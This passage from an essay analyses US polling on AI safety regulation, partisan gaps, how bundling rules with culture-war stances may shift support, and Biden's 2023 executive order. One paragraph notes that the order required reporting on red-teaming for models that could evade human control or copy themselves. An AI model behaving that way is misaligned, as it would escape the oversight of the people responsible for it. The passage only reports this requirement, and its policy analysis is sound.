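| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026, in Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done "too little" to regulate AI | Annenberg Public Policy Center, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 |

A majority of Republicans take the cautious side on every question, but the gaps between the parties are much larger in the independent polls than in AIPI's. AIPI's questions may hide a real division, or the gaps may differ because the polls covered different subjects. AIPI asked mainly about particular safeguards, while the independent pollsters asked about regulation in general or the pace of development. A Republican who distrusts regulation on principle may well oppose "strict regulation" but support an off switch. Because the sponsor and the subject change together, the table alone can't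 show which explains the larger gaps.

Two independent pollsters found almost no partisan gap on dangers from AI, which suggests that the subject matters at least in part. In the AP-NORC poll, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans said that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) puts the overall figure at about eight in ten adults. In a University of Maryland survey, 77% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans favoured a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons, with an international agency to enforce it. Neither result is about a testing or licensing rule, and people can want human control to be a priority without supporting a particular law. A July survey comes closer to an actual rule. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations*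 (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a test designed by the government.

The Annenberg question is also a flawed measure of opinion about rules because Republicans controlled the federal government in early 2026. A Republican who answered "too little" was criticising their own side, while a Democrat who gave the same answer was criticising opponents. In a March 2025 survey, Pew Research Center (2025) found Americans almost evenly divided on whether they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. The Washington Times (2026) reports that 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted it to do so. Republicans were therefore less likely than Democrats to want more regulation but more likely to trust the country to regulate well. Part of both gaps probably reflects which party held the presidency, although confirming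 that would require repeating the questions under a Democratic president.

In the UMass poll, Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect on support for strict regulation once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, age and ideology. This finding is weaker than it sounds because ideology is a large part of what separates the two parties, so holding it constant means comparing Democrats with Republicans who share their general outlook. Without these controls, the gap between the parties was 12 points, which is more relevant to a senator whose constituents differ in ideology as well as party.

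### China, data centres and jobs

Most arguments about AI policy involve a cost or a competing goal, and some of these divide the parties more than the safety rules do. Competition with China is the best-documented example. Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* describes a March 2025 survey in which 80% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought it worthwhile to try to keep the American lead in AI over China. That 27-point gap is wider than any in the table above.

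In the same survey, many voters wanted both things. 65% thought the lead worth protecting, and 62% wanted "strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if it slows innovation". Those shares add up to 127%, so at least 27% of voters held both views. Among Republicans, 80% cared about the lead and a majority wanted strict rules, so at least 30% held both views. Such voters can support a safety rule in one poll and, without changing their minds, hesitate in another where pollsters tell them that the rule would help China.

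*China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) cites a September 2026 Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But they split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and risk falling behind other countries. Trump's voters were particularly likely to put staying ahead first.

Democrats and Republicans differ little on whether to put safety ahead of innovation. In *Trump and AI*, an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September 2026, 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans said they prioritised safety over innovation. Innovation is a more abstract goal than beating China, which many Republicans already want to do, and voters may suspect that innovation mostly benefits technology companies.

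The Maryland researchers found no partisan gap in support for the weapons treaty, even after respondents read arguments for and against it. These included a version of the China argument, that giving up the weapons could give an advantage to enemies who kept them. One likely reason the parties agreed is that a treaty would also restrict those enemies, whereas a slowdown by American companies would not. If so, worries about China would reduce Republican support for an American pause more than for an international agreement. Overall support for the treaty fell from 81% in 2024 to 74%, which may mean that the argument about enemies has become more persuasive to people in both parties.

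The China results show that the parties can disagree about an AI policy when a question mentions its drawbacks, but they are not evidence of disagreement spillover. Competition with China bears directly on whether a slowdown is a good idea, and it is not a culture-war issue. A Republican who opposes a pause because it might help China is weighing a drawback of the policy. In Bonomi's experiments, by contrast, a speaker's view on abortion had nothing to do with the merits of a trade pact.

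The environment also divides the parties. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% of Democrats and 43% of Republicans supported limits on building data centres, a gap of 26 points, compared with 19 for stricter regulation of AI. AP-NORC also found Democrats more likely to rate environmental harm as an important consideration in AI policy. A bill that combined safety review with a halt to data centres, as Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez proposed, would therefore contain one part that most Republican voters support and another that most of them do not. This could easily lower Republicans' support for the bill as a whole. The poll does not show whether it would also lower their support for the safety review itself, because Reuters and Ipsos asked about the two policies separately.

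AP-NORC found Democrats and Republicans close together on making worker protection a priority, but they differ in how much they worry about their own work. When Annenberg asked employed people whether they worried about losing their job or hours to AI, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans said they did. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes a larger study in which the political scientist Sophie Borwein and colleagues asked about 6,000 adults in the United States and Canada who would gain and lose economically from AI. The researchers sorted people into four groups by their answers. Those who saw AI as a threat preferred policies to delay or prevent job losses, while optimists preferred retraining and education, and these outlooks tended to line up with party. Borwein's team expects politicians to exploit the division. Because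 the study concerned economic policy, presenting AI testing as a way to save jobs might move it from a subject on which the parties agree to one on which they are starting to disagree.

### Naming politicians

Opinion divides much more sharply by party when a question names politicians. Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate in 2024, would have handled AI regulation better or worse than President Trump. Among Democrats, 73% said better, compared with 8% of Republicans, a gap of 65 points. In the same survey, the gap on whether the government had done too little was 24 points. The 41-point difference can't be attributed to the politicians' names alone, because the two questions are about different judgments. Voters who want the same testing rule can still disagree about which president would have written it better.

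The partisan gap on AI regulation was also the smallest of any policy area Annenberg asked about, compared with 75 or 76 points for immigration, inflation and the economy. In each party, 22% expected Harris and Trump to handle AI regulation about equally well, while only 6% or 7% said the same about immigration.

The September poll in *Trump and AI* is more informative because the same people answered several related questions a day or two after the president dismissed fears of AI destroying humanity as a "hoax". The Associated Press reported his remark on 14 September.

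| Question | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prioritise safety over innovation | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 4% | 40% | 36 |
| Approve of Trump's performance as president | 4% | 77% | 73 |

Republicans were far less enthusiastic about Trump's AI policy than about Trump, mainly because many had no opinion of it. While 42% were unsure about his handling of AI, only 18% disapproved. Asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first, 42% of Republicans said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were unsure. Since 73% prioritised safety themselves, at least 31% of Republicans prioritised safety and did not believe that Trump put innovation first.

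Republicans who want AI testing and have not noticed any conflict with Trump might change their minds if they noticed one. Cohen's welfare experiments showed that partisans can reverse their opinion of a policy when they learn where their party stands. But these Republicans might equally keep wanting the tests and become less happy with the president. We can't tell which from a question about priorities in a single poll.

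Voters have not settled on which party to trust with AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Only about half of the people in each party thought their own side would do better. Other September polls disagree about which party leads. Rasmussen reported a significant advantage for Democrats, while *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican edge in a New York Times/Siena poll. Because these opinions are so loosely held, slight differences in wording or sampling could change the result.

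An older poll suggests that a politician's connection with a rule can divide voters without turning most of the other party against it. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) describes a poll from before that year's election in which 43% of Republicans wanted to repeal the Biden administration's executive order on AI, 20 points more than among Democrats. Without a comparable question about the order's contents that left out its origin, it is unclear how much of this gap was due to the order's connection with Biden.

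### Safety compared with bias and social values

In *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) asked people in the United States and Germany about four reasons for controlling what an AI system produces. Two of these reasons concern fairness and social values, which are closer to culture-war issues. They recruited 1,756 American adults through Prolific in March 2024 to match the population on age, sex and party. The German sample had 1,800 people.

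Respondents imagined choosing an AI service and rated the importance of four features from 1 (not important at all) to 7 (very important). The first was accurate and reliable information. The second was safety, meaning measures to stop the AI from producing "illegal, dangerous, or harmful content". The third was work to reduce bias and ensure "fairness and equity" between groups of people. The fourth was encouraging "positive societal values" and portraying society as it ought to be.

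To see how politics affected the ratings, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch fitted a regression for each feature. In simplified form it is

$$R_i = a + b\,C_i + d\,D_i + \text{controls} + \varepsilon_i$$

where $R_i$ is person $i$'s rating, $C_i$ is their ideology on a scale from 1 (liberal) to 7 (conservative), and $D_i$ is 1 for people who lean towards the Democratic Party and 0 for everyone else. The controls include age, gender, education, use of AI and support for free speech. The coefficient $b$ is the change in the rating for each step to the right, among people who are alike in party and the other traits. The table gives the averages for both countries and the political coefficients for the United States. An asterisk marks estimates that are statistically significant.

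| Feature | US average | German average | Each step towards conservative, US ($b$) | Leaning Democratic, US ($d$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 6.02 | 5.14 | −0.05* | +0.04 |
| Safety | 5.65 | 5.29 | −0.04 | +0.16 |
| Reducing bias | 5.54 | 4.75 | −0.11* | +0.05 |
| Promoting social values | 4.55 | 4.43 | +0.02 | +0.26* |

In the United States, ideology predicts how much people care about reducing bias, but has no clear relationship with how much they care about safety. This fits the idea that people broadly agree on safety but disagree on fairness, though reducing bias is only slightly more divisive. On a seven-point scale, the model predicts that a liberal Democrat (2 on the ideology scale) will rate reducing bias 0.49 points higher and safety 0.32 points higher than a conservative who does not lean Democratic (6 on the ideology scale). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch did not test whether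 ideology matters more for reducing bias than for safety, and the two estimates have overlapping margins of error.

Americans rated reducing bias almost as highly as safety, at 5.54 compared with 5.65. Women rated safety 0.69 points higher than comparable men did, about twice the gap between a liberal Democrat and a conservative.

The study's account of the fourth feature is misleading. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch write that ideology significantly predicts Americans' support for promoting social values, citing a coefficient of 0.15. They conclude that the American debate on the subject is more polarised. But 0.15 is the difference between the American and German slopes. Each step to the right lowered the rating by 0.13 in Germany and raised it by 0.02 in the United States, which is indistinguishable from zero. American liberals and conservatives who were alike in party and the other traits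 rated this feature about equally. The party difference was 0.26 and barely significant. The result may be weak because people can interpret "positive societal values" according to their own views, so a conservative may think of family and faith and a liberal of inclusion.

That vagueness limits what the study can show about culture-war issues. None of the four features mentions race, gender or immigration, and none is worded to favor one side. "Fairness and equity" between groups is the closest to a culture-war issue, but a conservative who worries that chatbots discriminate against conservatives could also rate it highly. A bill that required audits for racial bias, or one that banned "woke AI", would give people something more specific to oppose.

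Safety in this study is about harmful content in a product that the respondent might use, and has little to do with testing for loss of control or letting the government shut a system down. Respondents also rated each feature separately, so the study measures something like support for safety and for fairness before the two are combined in one policy. It can suggest which additions are likely to meet opposition, but not whether they would lead people to oppose the safety rules too.

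The Change Research question combined safety and fairness by asking about rules to make AI "safe and fair". A majority of Republicans favoured the rules, so the word "fair" did not drive most of them away. But every respondent saw that word, so we can't tell whether Republican support would have been higher, lower or the same if the question had said only "safe".

### Changes over time

Opinions of AI companies have become more partisan since 2024, according to the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual survey in which Americans rate the reputations of the country's most visible companies. The Washington Times reports that OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The ratings of Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok moved in the same direction.

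The newspaper links this shift to the Trump administration's support for the AI industry. That is plausible, because voters could see technology executives working with a president whom Republicans admire and Democrats dislike. But in the same survey, 35% of Democrats said their opinion of AI had become more positive over the past year, compared with 44% of Republicans, so the newspaper overstates the shift when it says Democrats now have "almost no favorable view" of AI companies.

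The exception is Anthropic, whose scores in the two parties were only 1 point apart. The company had fallen out with the administration early in 2026 over military uses of its models, which could have raised its scores among Democrats and lowered them among Republicans. The survey didn't include Anthropic before 2026, so there are no earlier scores to show whether the dispute changed anything. Anthropic may once have had a Republican lean like OpenAI's, or it may never have had one.

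Republicans and Democrats can differ in how they rate AI companies and still agree on safety rules. In June 2026, a month after the company ratings came out, AIPI found equal support in both parties for mandatory testing. But the ratings do show how quickly opinion on an AI-related subject can split by party, apparently without any link to abortion, immigration or gender. If Republicans grow fonder of AI companies, their support for AI rules could fall even if no advocate mentions a social issue.

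President Trump's statements in autumn 2026 were a chance to see whether a strong party cue would move opinion. Only two pollsters have comparable figures from before and after the "hoax" remark of 14 September. In Rasmussen's polls, the share of people who want regulation rose from 61% in March to 64% on 16 to 20 September. Each survey has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the margin on the change is about 4 points and the rise may be due to chance. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that the share of people in the Reuters/Ipsos series who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September, the highest since the question was first asked in March.

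So public concern showed no sign of collapsing. But if the two parties were equal in size, a 12-point rise among Democrats and a 6-point fall among Republicans would also produce Rasmussen's 3-point increase. Ruling this out would require the party figures from both dates.

The October Reuters/Ipsos poll includes party figures, but there are no earlier ones for comparison. Three weeks after Trump's remark, 61% of Republicans wanted stricter regulation, and a third of them thought the administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough. Most Republicans had evidently not taken the president's comment as a reason to oppose regulation. However, his message was inconsistent. He had dismissed the danger, but by the time of the poll he was also taking credit for addressing it, having announced that several major developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including independent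 audits.

### Why comparing polls cannot replace an experiment

None of these surveys tests the strong claim, because none randomly assigned some people to see an AI safety rule alone and others to see the same rule joined to a position on abortion, immigration or any other culture-war issue. None attached a politician's name to a rule at random, either. Everyone was asked the questions about Harris, Trump and Biden's order, and only the question about Biden's order was about a rule rather than a politician.

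It might seem possible to fill the gap by finding one poll about a plain safety rule and another about a rule with social content, and subtracting one partisan gap from the other. The difference between the two gaps would be

$$G_2 - G_1 = \Delta_{\text{content}} + \Delta_{\text{wording}} + \Delta_{\text{sample}} + \Delta_{\text{time}} + \text{chance}$$

where only $\Delta_{\text{content}}$ is the effect of the social content. The other terms are the effects of differences in the phrasing of the questions, in who answered and in when they did so. A randomised survey can hold all three constant, but two separate polls leave them mixed together with the effect of the content.

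Polls on AI regulation suggest how much the partisan gap can vary for reasons other than social content. The gap was 0 points for AIPI's question about mandatory tests and 24 for Annenberg's question about whether the government had done too little. Neither question mentioned a culture-war issue, so the whole difference must come from something else. In AIPI's own polling, the gap went from 0 points for "mandatory pre-release safety tests" to 12 for a "formal review process" within a single month. Republicans might have imagined engineers in the first case and bureaucrats in the second, or the questions might have differed in other ways. That 12-point change is about as large as the effect of abortion in Bonomi's trade-pact experiment, so anyone who compared two polls and attributed a difference that size to social content could be completely wrong.

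A pollster could adapt Bonomi's design to an AI testing rule. One group would rate the rule alone. A second would first read that the rule's sponsor holds a view on immigration associated with the left, and a third would read that the sponsor holds one associated with the right. A fourth group could learn only the sponsor's party, which would help separate the effect of the immigration view from the effect of the party it suggests.

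The main practical obstacle is sample size, because a change in the partisan gap involves four percentages, each with its own sampling error. If support is around 75% and 500 Democrats and 500 Republicans read each of two versions of a question, the margin of error on the change in the gap is about 8 points. A poll of 1,000 people divided between two versions might have only 200 from each party reading each one, which would raise the margin to about 12 points. A typical AI poll with a couple of randomised sentences added would therefore detect only a very large effect. Reliably detecting a 10-point change in the gap would take roughly 600 people from each party per version, or close to 5,000 partisans for a study with four versions.

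## Whether opposition spreads more readily than support

No experiment on AI has tested whether an advocate's social views lose more supporters than they win, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed. The trade experiment and the survey that added a pause on environmental rules to climate policies found losses without matching gains. In the Zika study, however, the immigration story raised concern in one group about as much as it lowered concern in another.

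### Why a rejected stance might count for more

Besides negativity bias, Marshall and colleagues suggest that loss aversion could explain their climate results, because people expect a loss to hurt more than an equal gain would please. For a voter judging a bill, a simple version of loss aversion is

$$V = b + g - \lambda \ell$$

where $V$ is the bill's value to the voter, $b$ is the value of its main policy, $g$ is what the voter gains from an added clause, $\ell$ is what the voter loses from it, and $\lambda$ is greater than 1. If $\lambda$ is 2, a clause worth 10 units to people who like it, and costing 10 units to people who don't, raises the bill's value by 10 for its fans and lowers it by 20 for its opponents. The clause could then reduce support for the bill even if as many voters liked it as disliked it.

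Marshall's team did not test either explanation. There is some evidence of negativity bias elsewhere in politics. In a preregistered experiment, psychologists described candidates to participants negatively and then positively, or in the opposite order. The negative description had a more lasting effect, even when participants knew the candidates' parties.

Loss aversion can't easily explain the trade results, because a pro-choice listener who takes a pro-life speaker's advice on trade gives up nothing on abortion. It fits bills better, since a voter who accepts a climate bill with an equity commission gets the commission too. Negativity bias might explain the trade results if people learn more about a speaker from one opinion they find offensive than from one they share.

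Bonomi's preferred explanation is identity threat, in which conflict with the speaker makes listeners think as members of their group and agreement does not. Experiments by Gennaioli and colleagues give this some support, since thinking about an enemy was enough to widen disagreement over policy. But Bonomi did not measure anger, attachment to a group, or whether listeners silently argued back. One test Bonomi proposes would compare a hostile attack with a principled disagreement that takes the same position. If threat is the cause, the hostile version should lose more support.

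Another possible explanation is that people use survey questions to protest. Coppock (2025), in *The Effects of Party Cues Are Not the Effects of Partisanship*, reanalysed an experiment in which respondents rated foods after learning that they were favourites of President Trump or President Obama. Partisans expressed more dislike for foods that the other party's leader enjoyed. Coppock wonders whether their tastes had changed or they were only showing disapproval of the leader. Some of Bonomi's respondents may have done the same with the trade pact. Such protests would produce losses of support without gains, because people who agree with a speaker have nothing to protest about. The real loss would then be smaller than the measured one.

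### How much room there was for a gain

These explanations may be unnecessary if a ceiling effect created the asymmetry. When 88% of a group already backs a rule, support can fall by 88 points but rise by only 12.

A fair comparison has to allow for this. In the trade experiment, a rejected abortion stance divided the odds of following the speaker's advice by about 2.3, whether the speaker favoured or opposed the pact. If agreement were equally powerful, a shared stance would multiply the odds by 2.3. The share of people following the advice would then rise from $p$, the share after the trade argument alone, to

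$$p' = \frac{2.3\,p}{1-p+2.3\,p}$$

The table compares the gain this formula predicts with the gain Bonomi measured, in percentage points.

| Speaker's advice | Followed it after the trade argument alone | Largest possible gain | Gain if agreement were equally powerful | Measured gain | Upper end of the margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join the pact | 86% | 14 | 7 | 2.4 | 6.9 |
| Stay out of the pact | 63% | 37 | 17 | 0.6 | 7.0 |

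When the speaker favoured the pact, a ceiling effect could explain most of the result. Even a fully symmetrical effect would have added only about 7 points, which is at the edge of the margin of error, and the argument had raised support by only about 2 points, so agreeing with the speaker about abortion had little persuasion to amplify. When the speaker opposed the pact, there was plenty of room for such an effect. The argument moved opinion by about 48 points but left more than a third of respondents unpersuaded, and sharing the speaker's view of abortion won over almost none of them.

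The percentages following the advice assume that support for the pact started at 84%. If that figure is off by a few points, the first row would be even harder to interpret, but the error would not remove the 37 points of room in the second.

The people who still supported the pact after an argument that moved opinion by 48 points may also have been unusually hard to persuade. A rejected stance could undo the argument's effect on anyone who had been persuaded, while a shared stance could work only on those who had resisted. The rejected stance undid about 43% of the persuasion. If the shared stance had turned 43% of the holdouts against the pact, opposition would have risen by 16 points, but the data are consistent with a rise of at most 7, or about a fifth of the holdouts. The difference between the two groups may therefore explain some of the asymmetry, although the holdouts would have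 to be less than half as easy to move.

The four-point scale can record people becoming more enthusiastic without changing sides. More than 85% of those who read no message chose "somewhat support" or "somewhat oppose", so most supporters could still have moved up to "strongly support". Using all four answers, Bonomi estimated that when the speaker backed the pact, a shared stance multiplied the odds of a more favourable answer by about 1.3, while a rejected stance divided them by 2.3. When the speaker opposed the pact, a shared stance made essentially no difference, while a rejected stance again changed the odds by a factor of 2.3.

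If the groups were roughly equal in size, the loss exceeds the gain by about 1.7 standard errors for the argument in favour and 3.3 for the argument against. Researchers usually look for a difference of at least about 2 standard errors, so only the argument against the pact gives clear evidence that disagreement has a stronger effect than agreement. An advocate of AI testing, however, is arguing *for* something that most people already support.

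A ceiling effect may also explain why the immigration story raised concern among the people whose outlook it suited but the global warming story did not. Egalitarian communitarians were already more worried than average without any mention of global warming, so hierarchical individualists had more room to become worried. Kahan and colleagues reported concern in standard deviations, so it is unclear how close the egalitarian communitarians were to the top of the scale.

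The climate survey had no such ceiling. Conservatives rated the climate policies at 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1 when they were presented alone, and only 0.46 when they were paired with the pause on environmental rules. Judging by the published t-statistics, that change has a margin of error of about 0.07. Liberals' ratings fell by 0.12, which is 0.10 more than conservatives' ratings rose. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.09, so the asymmetry is probably real but could be small. It could also reflect the choice of policy rather than psychology. In the polls that Marshall's team collected, cutting environmental regulation was more popular with conservatives than with liberals but fairly unpopular overall, so many conservatives may not have valued the pause much.

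### When allies do win support

*Polarizing Cues* (Nicholson, 2012) found that opposition spread more readily than support in experiments during the 2008 presidential election. Learning John McCain's or Barack Obama's position did not persuade members of his own party, but it pushed the other party's supporters away from it. An endorsement by President Bush likewise failed to persuade Republicans and turned Democrats against the policy.

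Most later evidence does not fit this pattern. According to Coppock, two decades of experiments have repeatedly found that a party's endorsement raises support among its own members as well as lowering it among opponents. In one experiment Coppock reanalysed, Democrats liked a plan for free vaccines more when President Biden backed it and less when Trump did, and Republicans did the opposite. Something similar happened outside the laboratory when New Zealand's Prime Minister John Key campaigned to change the national flag. Researchers surveyed about 6,800 people before and during the debate and found that supporters of Key's party were more likely to move towards the change, while opposition supporters were more likely to move away from it.

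People may also be less repelled by the other party's positions than they seem. When they hear that the other party supports a policy, they may assume that their own party opposes it, and then follow their own party. Fowler and Howell (2023) tested this by randomly varying the positions of both parties' leaders. In an example given by Hertz (2021), who replicated the work, respondents learned that the Republican Mitch McConnell preferred a minimum wage of $12.50 and the Democrat Nancy Pelosi preferred $15. Fowler and Howell found that when people knew their own leader's position, they moved *towards* the opposing leader's position too, though less strongly than towards their own leader's.

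Sevenans and van Erkel (2025), in *How Out-Party Cues Cause Citizens to Shift Their Policy Preferences*, found that people moved away from a position after learning that a party they disliked held it. They surveyed voters in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, in February and July 2018. The main comparison covered 473 people, some of whom learned the disliked party's real position before giving their opinion again. Those people shifted partly because they assumed, sometimes wrongly, that their own party disagreed with that position, but some of the shift remained after the researchers accounted for this assumption. That adjustment is less reliable than the experiment itself, because the researchers did not randomly assign what people believed about their own party. The issues were also more ideological than most of Fowler and Howell's, which may be why the results differ.

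Party endorsements may win support where a shared view of abortion did not because they tell people where their side stands on the policy itself. A Democrat can learn this about AI testing from hearing that Democratic leaders want it, but hearing that a stranger is also pro-choice doesn't tell a pro-choice listener what pro-choice people think of a trade pact. Surprise may matter too. *Can Leaders Persuade?* describes an experiment that used speeches for and against immigrants by both Obama and Trump, with an actor's recordings for comparison. The leaders changed people's beliefs when people had not expected the message from them.

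Social content could therefore win some support for an AI rule by making the rule look like a party's project. For example, an attack on immigration enforcement might persuade some Democrats that AI testing is a Democratic cause. The advocate would then lose fewer supporters overall than the strong claim predicts, but the partisan gap would be wider.

### Whether one party reacts more strongly

Psychologists have long debated whether conservatives reason in a more partisan way than liberals. *At Least Bias Is Bipartisan* (Ditto, Liu, Clark et al., 2018) combined 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants in total, that measured whether people judged the same information more favourably when it supported their political side. An earlier draft (Ditto, Liu et al., 2017) reported an average correlation of 0.248 for liberals and 0.247 for conservatives, which means that both groups rated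 agreeable information about half a standard deviation higher than disagreeable information.

The draft also found that which side was more biased depended on the topic, but the Association for Psychological Science's *Bias Is Blind*, a summary of the published version, describes the pattern as consistent across topics. Either way, an average over many subjects is a poor guide to which side would react more strongly to a particular dispute tied to AI.

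In *False Equivalence* (2019), Jonathan Baron and John Jost disputed the conclusion. They argued that researchers had chosen the issues and materials in these experiments for other purposes, in ways that would tend to hide differences between liberals and conservatives. They also pointed out that it can be rational to trust information more when it fits one's existing beliefs, so the experiments did not show who was biased. They thought other research suggested that liberals reason somewhat better on average. Ditto's team replied in *Partisan Bias and Its Discontents* and urged researchers to move beyond generalisations that ignore time and context.

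The bundling experiments avoid this dispute by measuring lost support directly, whatever the listener's reasons. The next table splits Bonomi's main results by the listener's view of abortion. It gives the change, in percentage points, in the share of people who followed the speaker's trade advice, with standard errors in brackets.

| Listeners | Speaker's advice | Speaker's abortion stance rejected | Speaker's abortion stance shared |
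|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-choice | Join the pact | −14.5 (2.6) | +1.5 (2.3) |
| Pro-choice | Stay out of the pact | −22.4 (3.9) | +1.6 (3.8) |
| Pro-life | Join the pact | −12.2 (5.9) | +2.3 (4.4) |
| Pro-life | Stay out of the pact | −12.4 (6.6) | −3.3 (5.9) |

Listeners on both sides of the abortion debate became less willing to follow advice from a speaker who offended them. Averaged over the two kinds of advice, the drop was 6 points larger among pro-choice listeners, with a margin of error of about 10, so the reactions could easily be equal. If they differ, these figures lean towards a stronger reaction on the left, the opposite of what one might expect from Baron and Jost's argument. However, they compare people by their views on abortion, not by party.

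The two main groups in the Zika study also reacted about equally, with concern falling by about 0.3 standard deviations in each after the story that clashed with its outlook. The climate survey is weak evidence about which side is more sensitive, because its liberal and conservative additions were so different. None of this evidence gives advocates reason to think that either party would overlook content it dislikes.

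### Why moral issues might influence technical ones

Bonomi describes moral issues as "triggers" of disagreement spillovers and unfamiliar economic policies as "targets". Respondents rated their knowledge of abortion at about 7.7 on an 11-point scale and of trade at about 4.5. They rated the importance of abortion at about 7.5 and of trade at 5.4. Someone with a firm opinion on abortion may have no settled opinion on the pact and may welcome any clue, including what sort of person recommends it.

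One result from the tests in the reverse direction, which were too small to settle the matter, complicates this account. Among people who already supported the pact, the share taking the pro-life side was 5.4 points higher (standard error 3.1) when the pro-life speaker also endorsed the pact. If real, this would be an *agreement* spillover from a technical issue to a moral one, which would be very surprising under the identity model. It is probably chance. Bonomi made four comparisons of this kind, and if no effect existed, at least one would still look this strong about a third of the time.

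Like the trade pact, AI testing is technical, unfamiliar and popular, so it is a likely target. But it is also a form of government regulation, and opinions about regulation are now correlated with moral views. Using Pew surveys, Bonomi calculated that the correlation between people's views on abortion and on whether regulating business does more harm than good rose from 0.05 in 2004 to 0.37 in the late 2010s. The correlation between views on immigration and regulation rose from 0.13 to 0.36. A conservative who thinks of an AI rule as an off switch may have no partisan feeling about it, but one who thinks of it as more regulation may already have some suspicion that it is a left-wing policy. If its sponsor then took a left-wing stance, that would confirm the suspicion.

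If voters came to care about AI as much as they care about abortion, they might judge an advocate's advice on other subjects by the advocate's position on AI. The advocate's social views would also have less effect on voters' opinions of AI rules. Pollsters could watch for this by asking people how much they know about AI policy and how important it is to them, as Bonomi did for trade and abortion.

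### What the asymmetry would mean for an AI rule

When support is already high, bundling can lose more supporters than it gains, even if agreement and disagreement are equally powerful. In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans supported a guaranteed off switch. Suppose a sponsor adds a left-wing stance that every Democrat shares and every Republican rejects, and that the stance changes the odds of support by a factor of 2.3, as in the trade experiment. Republican support would fall to 68%. If agreement were as powerful as disagreement, Democratic support would rise to 94%, and the partisan gap would grow from 5 points to 26. With parties of equal size, overall support would still fall from 85.5% to 81%. If agreement had no effect, Democratic support would stay at 88%, the gap would grow to 20 points, and overall support would fall to 78%.

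If the rule were tied to a right-wing stance, Democratic support would fall to 76%, while Republican support would be between 83% and 92%, or 7 to 16 points higher. These figures are illustrative, and they exaggerate the split because no real issue divides the parties perfectly.

In the trade experiment, bundling strengthened the link between views on abortion and trade only when it matched the existing slight tilt, in which pro-choice people favored the pact a little more. Bundles that ran against this tilt left no clear link. Democrats already favor most AI rules slightly more than Republicans do, so adding right-coded content to a rule might at first make opinion look less partisan, because Democrats would be abandoning a rule they had supported more strongly.

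## Where AI safety measures have been joined to contested social content

Since 2023 politicians have repeatedly joined AI safety rules to culture-war issues, and their opponents have explained in public what they disliked.

### Biden's executive order

The largest measure to combine AI safety with contested social content is *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The first of its eight principles is that AI "must be safe and secure". The fourth ties AI policy to "advancing equity and civil rights" and builds on an earlier order about racial equity, so it counts as a culture-war issue in the sense used here. Other principles concern workers' right to bargain collectively, consumer protection and privacy.

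The main safety rule applied to companies building "dual-use foundation models", large general-purpose models that could help people make biological weapons or launch powerful cyberattacks, or that could evade human control. These companies had to tell the government about their training plans, their security measures for finished models, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. Until officials set a different threshold, the rule covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. Companies did not need permission to release a model.

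The safety and equity provisions in Biden's order were mostly in separate parts, but they overlapped in the definition of red-teaming. The order described it as a search for flaws "such as harmful or discriminatory outputs", unforeseen behaviour and misuse, so a test for racial bias could count. However, the tests that companies had to report at first concerned biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, models that copy themselves and the manipulation of events.

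Republicans attacked both the regulation and the social content. At a rally in late 2023, Donald Trump promised to repeal the order and, according to Defense One (2024), to ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party (2024) promised in its July platform to repeal an order that "hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology. The promise is in the chapter on the economy, between paragraphs on cryptocurrency and space travel, far from the party's pledges on critical race theory and gender.

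Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, focused much more on regulation. In remarks that month, published by the committee as *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*, he called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". He accused large AI companies of exaggerating them to win rules that would keep out competitors, and warned that heavy regulation would help China. He mentioned bias once, in a mocking list of the harms that a new bureaucracy would supposedly prevent: disinformation, bias, climate change and "the entire annihilation of the human race".

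That list can support either side of the argument about bundling. Cruz's case against safety regulation didn't depend on equity, so he would probably have opposed a purely technical order too. But he also presented human extinction as one more item on a familiar left-wing agenda, which is how Kahan and colleagues think a risk becomes divisive. Cruz then proposed an amendment to rescind Biden's order, and the committee blocked it 14 to 12. The vote followed party lines, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Republicans Suggest Trump Should Rescind Biden's AI EO* (2024).

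Another critic, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to how Biden had made the policy. In a statement carried in the institute's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI executive order*, he said that acting alone through a 110-page order had "quickly politicized this issue" and ended growing cooperation in Congress. If he is right, Biden would have lost some Republican support even if the order had contained only the safety rules.

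The Republican platform called for repealing the order, but fewer than half of Republican voters wanted to repeal it in the pre-election poll described earlier.

### The repeal

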